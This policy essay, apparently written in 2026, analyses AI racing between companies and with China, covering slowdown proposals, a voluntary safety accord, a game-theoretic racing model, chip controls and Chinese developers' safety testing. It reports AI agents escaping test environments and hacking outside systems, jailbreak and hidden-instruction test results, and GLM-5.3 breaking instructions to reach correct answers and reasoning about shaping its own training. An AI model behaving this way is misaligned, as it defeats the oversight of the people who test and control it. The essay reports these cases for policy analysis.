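On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives as one reason that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. He also wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, a phrase too vague to show whether that share was growing. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Jensen Huang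 of Nvidia had already publicly opposed a slowdown.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer customers. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the companies could begin without one. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

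Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration saw the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors. Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

OpenAI did stop some work on its own. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment. Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Pausing training is stronger evidence of caution than delaying a release, but OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI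 executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI could have used some of its lead over China to act on those warnings.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (another name for SpaceXAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company to set up four layers of control:

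- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audits, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. It mentions that turning the steps into law might make sense later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

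The accord could make testing more thorough, but none of its four layers requires a company to hold back a model until it passes or to move compute to safety research.

### What one company can achieve by slowing down

Gan's model of three equal AI companies shows why the lack of a speed limit might matter so much. It covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making its AI stronger. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

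A company will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. The smallest reduction that makes a month's delay worthwhile is:

- under a rule that binds every company: r
- for a company that is racing: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures the value lost by waiting, and N is the number of companies. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets r at 0.0025, N at 3, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company needs a cut of 0.0825, or 33 times as much, to accept the same delay.

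The difference has two causes. A racing company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it needs three times the reduction to make up for waiting. It also risks losing the prize to a rival, and that risk accounts for 0.075 of the 0.0825. The industry as a whole doesn't face this risk, because one of the three companies will win the prize anyway.

| Policy | Compute spent on stronger AI | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
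|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one company almost stops, risk falls only about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. But the antitrust plaintiffs accept only one form of self-restraint by companies, which is slowing down alone. Anthropic's promise to do this lasted until February 2026.

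Gan also applies the model to the accord. If audits led all three companies to raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That is slightly lower than if one company almost stopped, even though the companies would also put more compute into making their AI stronger. But the accord does not require any increase in safety's share, and a fivefold increase would be very large. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4 percent.

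### How far to trust these figures

The 18 months and the 75 percent are illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, not forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on stronger AI, then chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the competition between companies must be if they race this hard, but it cannot show that they do.

A common rule still helps a great deal if the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe under racing at 25 percent, the rule reduces it to about 4 percent. But if the chance under racing is below about 12 percent, or if takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the companies spend half their compute on stronger AI. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. Those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full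 speed, so the figure for the model should be higher.

The 69 months are not a recommendation either, because Gan's common rule maximises only the companies' joint value. The model leaves out what patients and other customers would lose by waiting an extra 51 months, and what the rest of the world would lose in a catastrophe. It also assumes that each company picks one level of research and keeps to it, so it can't represent a company that speeds up when it sees a rival do so.

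### A lead over China does not end competition at home

The three companies in Gan's model have no foreign rival, which is like having an unlimited lead over China, yet they still race. Going from two companies to four shortens the takeoff from 28 months to 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 percent to 81 percent. The number of American competitors can therefore matter a great deal even when China is no threat.

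Chip controls could still be useful once a common rule existed. A rule that delayed takeoff by 12 months would cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent, but Congress would hardly accept that delay if China could overtake American companies in the meantime. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. The two models are too different to combine exactly, but together they suggest that a lead of about the present size might be enough for a useful delay. If so, American developers need a common rule more urgently than they need a larger lead. Without that rule, each developer would still have a reason to use the extra months from tighter chip controls to race the others.

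Open publication could also end the race among American companies. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI stronger, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow down to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese developers could read the same findings, so the United States would lose much of its lead in methods. A government that wants both a lead over China and less racing at home would have to get American companies to share findings with each other but not with foreign companies, or limit the speed of development by law.

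### What safety rules would cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses arithmetic to argue that America could easily stay ahead under the safety rules that legislators have actually proposed. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

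Alexander estimates that two nonprofits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. If America could train a model 10 times as large as China's best without the rules, the extra 2 percent would reduce that to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

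The delay is also tiny. If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, developers make up a 2 percent increase in cost in about five days. Alexander also considers a case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and legislators pass ten such rules, each adding 10 percent. Training costs would then double, and making up the difference would take six months, about as long as the whole American lead in models.

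He compares this with selling chips to China. Using the Institute for Progress's projections for 2026, he calculates that America would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales. A fall from 10 times to twice as much would shorten America's lead by about 14 months at the same rate of improvement, if it lasted long enough to change each country's total stock of chips. People who oppose safety rules because of China should therefore worry far more about chip sales than about those rules.

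Alexander's figures are persuasive for testing and disclosure. They also imply that the United States does not need a large lead to adopt these rules, since it would stay ahead after a five-day delay even if China were only a month behind. A lead matters for longer delays, such as a six-month pause or the 12-month delay in Gan's model, which Alexander's estimate of 1 or 2 percent does not cover.

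### The case that a short lead is not worth the risk

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, also wants stronger regulation but takes the opposite view of the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that advantages in AI disappear within months, so a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead takes on "permanent risks for temporary benefits". He calls this bargain the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

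Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is a popular test in which users vote for the better of two AI answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This probably exaggerates how far China caught up, since Epoch AI's measurements put Chinese models more months behind at the end of 2025 than at the start. But even an average lead of seven months is short, which supports Abiri's point that a rival will soon have the same dangerous abilities.

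The risks can last much longer than the lead. Abiri argues that weak oversight would let models spread knowledge of biological weapons, which no government could take back, and that racing countries might deploy AI systems nobody can control. He accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's superiority had decisive benefits for national security. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. If he is right, a lead of a few months could greatly benefit the winner, but skipping safety work in those months would also be especially dangerous.

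### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies have cited competition with China in opposing safety rules while American models were ahead. Abiri collects many examples from 2025. In January, Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. In March, OpenAI warned the government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

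In May Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The ban did not become law. In September 2026, Leavy (2026) used the same argument to attack Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

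According to Abiri, even Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, but the reason he gave was how fast AI was advancing. His change of position is therefore only weak evidence that the lead made him more cautious, though he might not have proposed slowing down if China had been level with the United States.

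Supporters of chip controls reply that a smaller lead would make regulation even harder. Senators who resist safety rules when China is several months behind are unlikely to welcome them once China has caught up. This is plausible but untested, because the American lead has never disappeared. Alexander also argues that anyone who wants to keep the lead small to avoid alarming China can't consistently reject safety rules because they might shrink the lead.

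The reply also depends on opponents of regulation caring how large the lead is. Alexander's account of Sacks suggests that some do not. Sacks opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the chip controls. By Alexander's figures, loosening the controls would shrink America's lead far more than safety regulation would. Such opponents may keep citing China as a reason not to regulate, however far behind it falls.

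## Checking how chip scarcity affects safety work at Chinese developers

A Chinese developer could cause an accident without winning the race, so the case for chip denial also depends on how Chinese companies behave when they are short of chips. In the Stafford model, a capable laggard that loses ground may start to gamble, while a weak one may give up. Scarcity could affect real companies in four ways:

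- They have less compute for testing and safety research.
- They build powerful models later, so at any given date they have less to make safe.
- They release more open-weight models, which outsiders can run and improve on their own chips. Anyone can then remove the safeguards.
- They train more on American models' answers, which may copy the abilities without the safety training.

### How short of chips the companies are

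Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about access to chips, as Feith noted. Prices suggest that Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of the GLM models, known in China as Zhipu) may be short of chips too.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai described the price rises in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its peak-hour price for V4 Pro from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Moonshot charged 100 yuan for Kimi K3, three to four times the price of its predecessor, and Z.ai had raised prices several times. OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by about 80 percent that same month. The article attributes the Chinese increases to a change of strategy, from winning customers with low prices to making money from them. But a company without enough chips to meet demand would also charge more at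 busy hours.

Some people in China say chip scarcity directly hurts safety work. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a large AI conference in Shanghai, several Chinese contacts said American restrictions leave developers with fewer resources for testing. They may be right, but anyone who wants the controls lifted has a reason to make this argument.

Most tests of a finished model need little compute. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3's ability to attack a simulated company network, they made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Even if Moonshot charged its output price for every token, the ten attempts would cost at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. A company with enough chips to sell a model to the public can afford that.

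Other safety work uses much more compute. Researchers may have to train many versions of a model to learn which methods make it behave well, and filters that check every question and answer need chips for as long as the service runs. Scarcity is more likely to reduce this work than to prevent tests before release. The size of the reduction depends on what each company cuts first. In the Jensen model, more expensive compute can make developers either safer or less safe.

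### What Chinese developers publish and promise

Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own, according to the Asia Society. Z.ai's behaviour in 2026 was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it published no results on the model's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability.

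Two months later Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, holding back the model's parameters for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen safeguards. It offered the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote a researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai also worked with more than ten security teams to look for flaws in widely used software. They found 2,436 flaws and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases.

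This delay required little compute from Z.ai, so chip scarcity did not hinder it. But restricting a function to verified users stops working once anyone can download the model.

Signed promises are weak evidence of what companies do. Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each promising to publish a plan for handling severe risks. Two of the other signers, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, received failing safety grades two years later.

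### Testing the safeguards

In September 2025, the US government's testing office, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models, according to NIST. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

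GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. CAISI also tried 31 known attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked the model. On both biology questions and hijacking, GLM-5.2 was more careful than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but less careful than the American ones.

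The weakness in refusals appeared when requests didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build working attacks on ten known software flaws, with up to 300 messages for each, and the model never refused. According to NIST, Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either.

In these tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, but left the American companies' filters on. The results are a fair comparison of what a criminal could get from each model, but a poorer guide to how much work each company put into training its model to behave safely.

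GLM-5.3 was more capable than GLM-5.2, and still had weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an independent test supports its finding. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that when the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks to carry out, the model refused none and completed three at least once.

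### Testing the model's own behaviour

Irregular also found a problem that matters more for accidents. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. Training can reinforce this kind of rule-breaking if a developer rewards correct answers without checking how the model reached them.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, reviewed records of ordinary tests of GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its answers might shape later models through training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them after release. In the examples Apollo found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted.

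Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers and the model may learn to work out what earns the reward. Scarcity might contribute indirectly, because a company unable to train a bigger model might use more reinforcement learning to improve the one it has. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 this way, keeping almost the same underlying model and running longer and larger reinforcement learning. But Z.ai said it did so because the existing model still had room to improve, and American developers also use reinforcement learning heavily.

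### What a delay in capability achieved

The best evidence that slower Chinese progress reduces danger comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026 Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a program in 41 attempts to exploit a flaw, while the best American models did so about 20 times. But it completed the network attack once in ten tries, so it could already threaten a small, poorly defended company.

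The partners who received Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 became available for public download at the end of August, and Fasano and colleagues describe it as similarly strong at building complete attacks. Defenders therefore had four to five months to repair software before such abilities became widely available.

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent on the exploit-building test. In August, Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's score may not be strictly comparable with CAISI's, but it suggests that the company closed most of the gap in two months.

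### Open-weight release as a response to containment

UK AISI, Britain's government AI security institute, explains that a developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

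A developer short of chips has good reasons to accept this. Customers who download a model run it on their own hardware, and outside programmers improve it for free. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, add that open models protect Chinese users from losing access to foreign technology. They also note that Chinese open models multiplied after 2022, and that Z.ai and Moonshot moved towards more open release.

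To test for a link with American policy, the researchers counted forks, which are copies of a software project that a developer makes to work on, in the weeks around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers associated with China, or about one extra fork for every seven projects, and by 0.012 per project among developers associated with the United States.

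This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Jin and colleagues inferred a developer's country from the hour of the day. They assigned every fork up to hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub, which hosts the projects, records timestamps in Universal Time. If they used those timestamps unchanged, their "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also published V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a popular new model attracts forks regardless of US policy. One of the four events was a law subsidising American chip factories, which did not itself deny China anything.

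Fork counts also measure how many people use open software, so they can't explain why a company publishes its model. Jin and colleagues describe their results only as consistent with a response to containment, and they found that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls. The controls therefore did not create China's preference for open models, though they may well have strengthened it.

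Open release also has some safety benefits. Irregular tested the same version of GLM-5.3 that anyone could download, and UK AISI says that some safety research requires access to a model's parameters. This outside scrutiny may partly make up for Chinese developers' less thorough testing for accidents, but it helps much less against misuse, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies if researchers find a dangerous ability.

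### Training on rivals' answers

Distillation could copy a model's abilities without its safety because American companies rely partly on filters outside the model. A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers may pick up some of its tendency to refuse requests, but does not get the filters.

Copying may also leave out dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was relatively poor at building attacks. If filters on American models block most requests for attacks, there would be few such answers to copy.

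Distillation may also contribute less to Chinese progress than Feith's accusations suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai attributes the GLM-5.3 model's rapid improvement in hacking to the company's further training. So far, there is little evidence that scarcity makes Chinese models less safe through distillation.

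### Do companies with fewer chips take less care?

If scarcity were the main cause of weak safety work, companies with plenty of chips should do much better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which three of nine companies failed, allows a rough check. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public information and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

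| Developer | Access to advanced chips | Answered the survey | Failed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | Plentiful | No | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Plentiful | Yes | No |
| Alibaba (China) | Limited by controls | No | No |
| Z.ai (China) | Limited by controls | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | Limited by controls | No | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Limited mainly by money | No | Yes, with the lowest grade |

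Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also answered the survey and passed. xAI is the clearest counterexample to the scarcity explanation, since it trained Grok 4 with far more compute than any known Chinese model of 2025 used. The previous index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), gave xAI, Meta and all three Chinese companies failing grades on existential safety (preparing for the loss of control over very powerful AI), and gave the three leading American developers only a D.

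Mistral is the closest comparison for how a Chinese developer might behave without the controls. It is far smaller than the American leaders and also publishes open-weight models, but it can buy any chip it can afford. Its last place suggests that being small and behind may be bad for safety work even without chip restrictions, though one company is a very small sample.

The grades also reward openness about safety work. Three of the four companies that ignored the survey failed, and none of the five that answered it did. A secretive company that tested thoroughly could therefore get a poor grade.

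Comparing companies within China also doesn't show that developers with fewer chips take less care. Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud providers, while Z.ai is a much smaller company that the US government blacklisted in January 2025. Yet Z.ai answered the survey, delayed a release for safety reasons, and built a model that resisted attacks better than other Chinese models. In the United States, having plenty of chips did not prevent failures. Weeks before the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

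### Before and after the controls

Chinese safety research grew after the controls began. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months to May 2024. Its report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), says the papers' quality and relevance had increased substantially.

This shows that scarcity did not halt safety research, but it may still have done harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and interest in AI and its dangers rose everywhere. Without the controls, China might have produced more safety research, or the same number of papers with larger experiments. Companies had barely begun to sell chatbots before the rule, so their earlier safety practices are not a useful baseline.

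### Other explanations for weak safety work

Regulation explains the pattern at least as well as chips do. According to the Asia Society, Chinese authorities focus more on information security and whether AI output follows the state's content rules than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A company that did only what the law requires would neglect these dangers however many chips it had. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that a recent revision of China's Cybersecurity Law mentions risk monitoring and safety oversight but creates no new binding duties for AI developers.

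Official attention to safety is growing, though. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's main AI regulator, that emphasized advanced AI risks much more than the organization's earlier publications did. The report proposed emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of dangerous models. If such ideas became law, Chinese developers might improve their safety work without more chips.

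Testing is a heavier burden for small developers than for large ones because much of its cost is the same for both. Alexander's allowance of $25 million a year for testing is tiny compared with OpenAI's training costs, but it would have taken almost a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million. The expense would strain Z.ai's finances far more than OpenAI's, even though staff in Beijing may cost less and Z.ai could probably raise the money, given that investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026.

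Chinese companies also race one another, and denying chips to all of them does not remove the pressure to release before a domestic rival. Yicai describes new models appearing almost weekly between June and August 2026. After the release of Kimi K3, someone asked Z.ai's founder online whether GLM still had a chance, and the founder promised a model better than "epic".

### The missing figure

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of compute goes to safety in either country. Amodei has given no figure for Anthropic, and the 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a Chinese developer that loses chips cuts all its work equally or cuts safety first.

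Suppose a developer's compute falls from 100 units to 60. If it keeps using 5 percent for safety, its safety compute falls from 5 units to 3, but it also builds a less powerful model. If it protects performance by cutting the safety share to 2 percent, only 1.2 units are left for safety. Keeping the share at 5 percent might leave the race no more dangerous than before, while cutting it would probably make the race more dangerous.

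From 17 February 2027, the November 2026 rule on rented computing should affect Chinese companies that rent large clusters abroad much more than those that rely on chips in China. If the companies that lose the most compute test less, publish less about safety or release models with weaker safeguards than the others, that would be better evidence that scarcity harms safety work than any comparison available now.

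## Judging whether China reads the controls as a threat

The controls may change what China's leaders believe as well as what its companies can build. In the Armstrong model, a bigger lead makes the leading side more careful unless enmity grows proportionally more than the lead, so the effect of the controls depends partly on how Beijing interprets them. China's ministries call the controls an attempt to suppress the country's technology industry. China's actions are harder to interpret, because it has retaliated strongly against some American measures, answered others mainly with words, and held back from buying many of the chips that Washington agreed to sell.

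### Fear or ambition

The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. One arms out of fear, and the other arms too because it cannot be sure of the reason. The first state knows its own intentions were peaceful, so it takes the other's response as proof of hostility. The usual example is the run-up to the First World War. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand, and only firmness restrains it. It treats concessions as weakness and demands more, as Hitler did after the Munich agreement of 1938.

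The models imply opposite policies. In a spiral, threats make the conflict worse and reassurance can end it. But if the rival is an aggressor, threats restrain it and reassurance encourages it. Jervis thought each model fitted some conflicts, so a government has to work out what its rival wants before it chooses a policy.

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis described how even peaceful states frighten one another when the steps each takes to protect itself make others less secure. This dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress worries few neighbours because it can't cross a border, but a tank division could be there to defend or to invade. If states can tell the difference, those that only want security can recognise each other by what they build.

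### Can Beijing tell a chip ban from containment?

A chip ban meant to slow China's army would look much like one meant to slow its economy. The same processor can train a military planning system or a shopping assistant, and the American thresholds are mostly based on a chip's performance, regardless of what the buyer wants it for.

American officials have made the second reading more plausible. Members of the Biden administration privately told reporters they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", according to Transformer. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials first worried about misuse of AI in general, then focused on China and on slowing its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The restrictions also spread well beyond chips. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington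 think tank CSIS, reports that the United States blacklisted an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024, though many of these had helped Russia evade controls.

Even selling chips can look hostile to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended H20 sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which gave Beijing a reason to distrust the offer.

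How threatening a chip ban looks also depends on what people expect AI to do. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right, denying China chips could leave it defenceless, which is close to Jervis's worst case. Transformer reports that China's top economic planning body has instead compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A country that gets such a technology late becomes poorer but can still defend itself. So American claims that AI will be decisive make the same chip rule look more threatening to China.

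### What each model predicts

If the spiral model is right, tightening the controls should intensify the rivalry and loosening them should ease it. Under the deterrence model, China should instead make further demands if the US loosens the controls and show restraint if the US holds firm.

China's response to concessions is better evidence of whether it sees the controls as a threat than its retaliation after a new restriction. An ambitious rival would also retaliate to test American resolve, even if it didn't feel threatened.

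The controls also lack part of what deterrence requires. To deter a rival, a government has to tell it what to avoid and promise to hold back if it complies. The chip rules set conditions for sellers and buyers, but they don't specify anything the Chinese government could do to get them lifted, so they can weaken China without giving Beijing a reason to behave differently.

Another possibility, outside Jervis's models, is that Beijing wants independence from American technology whatever Washington does, and treats each new rule as a move in a negotiation. It would then retaliate when it had the means, trade concessions, and limit its purchases of American chips even when it could get them.

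### Retaliation from 2022 to 2025

China's main weapon has been its control of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries depend on.

| Date | American move | China's response | Other disputes at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule | Condemnation, then licensing of gallium, germanium and other materials from 2023 | Growing American blacklist |
| April 2025 | Very high tariffs, then the H20 ban | Licensing of several rare earths | Mainly tariffs |
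| May 2025 | Guidance on Huawei's AI chips | A halt to rare-earth exports | Tariffs |
| June to August 2025 | Agreement to allow H20 sales again | Rare-earth licences, but pressure on companies not to buy H20s | Wider trade deal |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries | Rare-earth controls reaching into other countries | Terms of the June deal |
| Late 2025 | Subsidiary rule suspended | Much of the new rare-earth regime suspended | Wider trade truce |
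| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Limited purchases | Truce in force |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented computing | Threat of countermeasures, while a summit went ahead | Taiwan, farm trade and rare earths |

China's mild response in 2022 is weak evidence of how threatened it felt, because it was still building the means to retaliate. In 2020 it had passed an export control law modelled on the American one, but it did not require licences to export gallium and germanium until 2023, and only by 2025 could it retaliate within weeks.

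China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 are poor evidence of how it reads the chip controls. CSIS describes them as a response to the tariffs, which Trump announced a week before the H20 letter. China's responses in May and September are better evidence, because each came immediately after American technology controls. However, the September rule covered subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in every industry, not only chips.

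In both cases Beijing escalated sharply. Two weeks after the September rule, it claimed the power to regulate foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths, copying how the United States controls foreign-made chips. This fits the spiral model better than the deterrence model, because China was reacting to a new restriction, not a concession. CSIS adds that Washington had at least implicitly promised in June not to issue new controls.

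But both governments suspended their measures within weeks. A real spiral should be harder to stop, because each side has come to believe the other is hostile. CSIS calls the sequence an escalatory spiral, but it also says both sides were using export controls as bargaining tools, which better explains the quick truce.

### What China did with American concessions

Neither of Jervis's models predicts that a country will turn down much of what its rival offers. By their logic, a frightened China would have welcomed the H20 and H200, and an ambitious one would have taken them and demanded Blackwell chips.

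In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged capability of its chips, which Nvidia denied they had. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) interpreted the summons as a signal of a harder push for self-sufficiency. Grunewald estimates that the H200s that reached mainland China amount to only about 2 percent of the number Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. American licensing conditions probably account for some of the shortfall.

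US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had an interest in playing down the sales, but *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, also says that Beijing was accepting fewer and fewer deliveries. Beijing had not stopped them altogether. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. In November the company said it was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why.

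A government that expects another ban has good reason not to depend on what it can buy now. When the United States cut off chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and CSIS found that Beijing's urgency outlasted the ban. Tightening controls may therefore create distrust faster than loosening them removes it, if loosening removes it at all. The late-2025 truce offered only temporary reassurance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) scheduled the subsidiary rule to return automatically in November 2026 unless the agency extended the pause. The agency extended it by two months.

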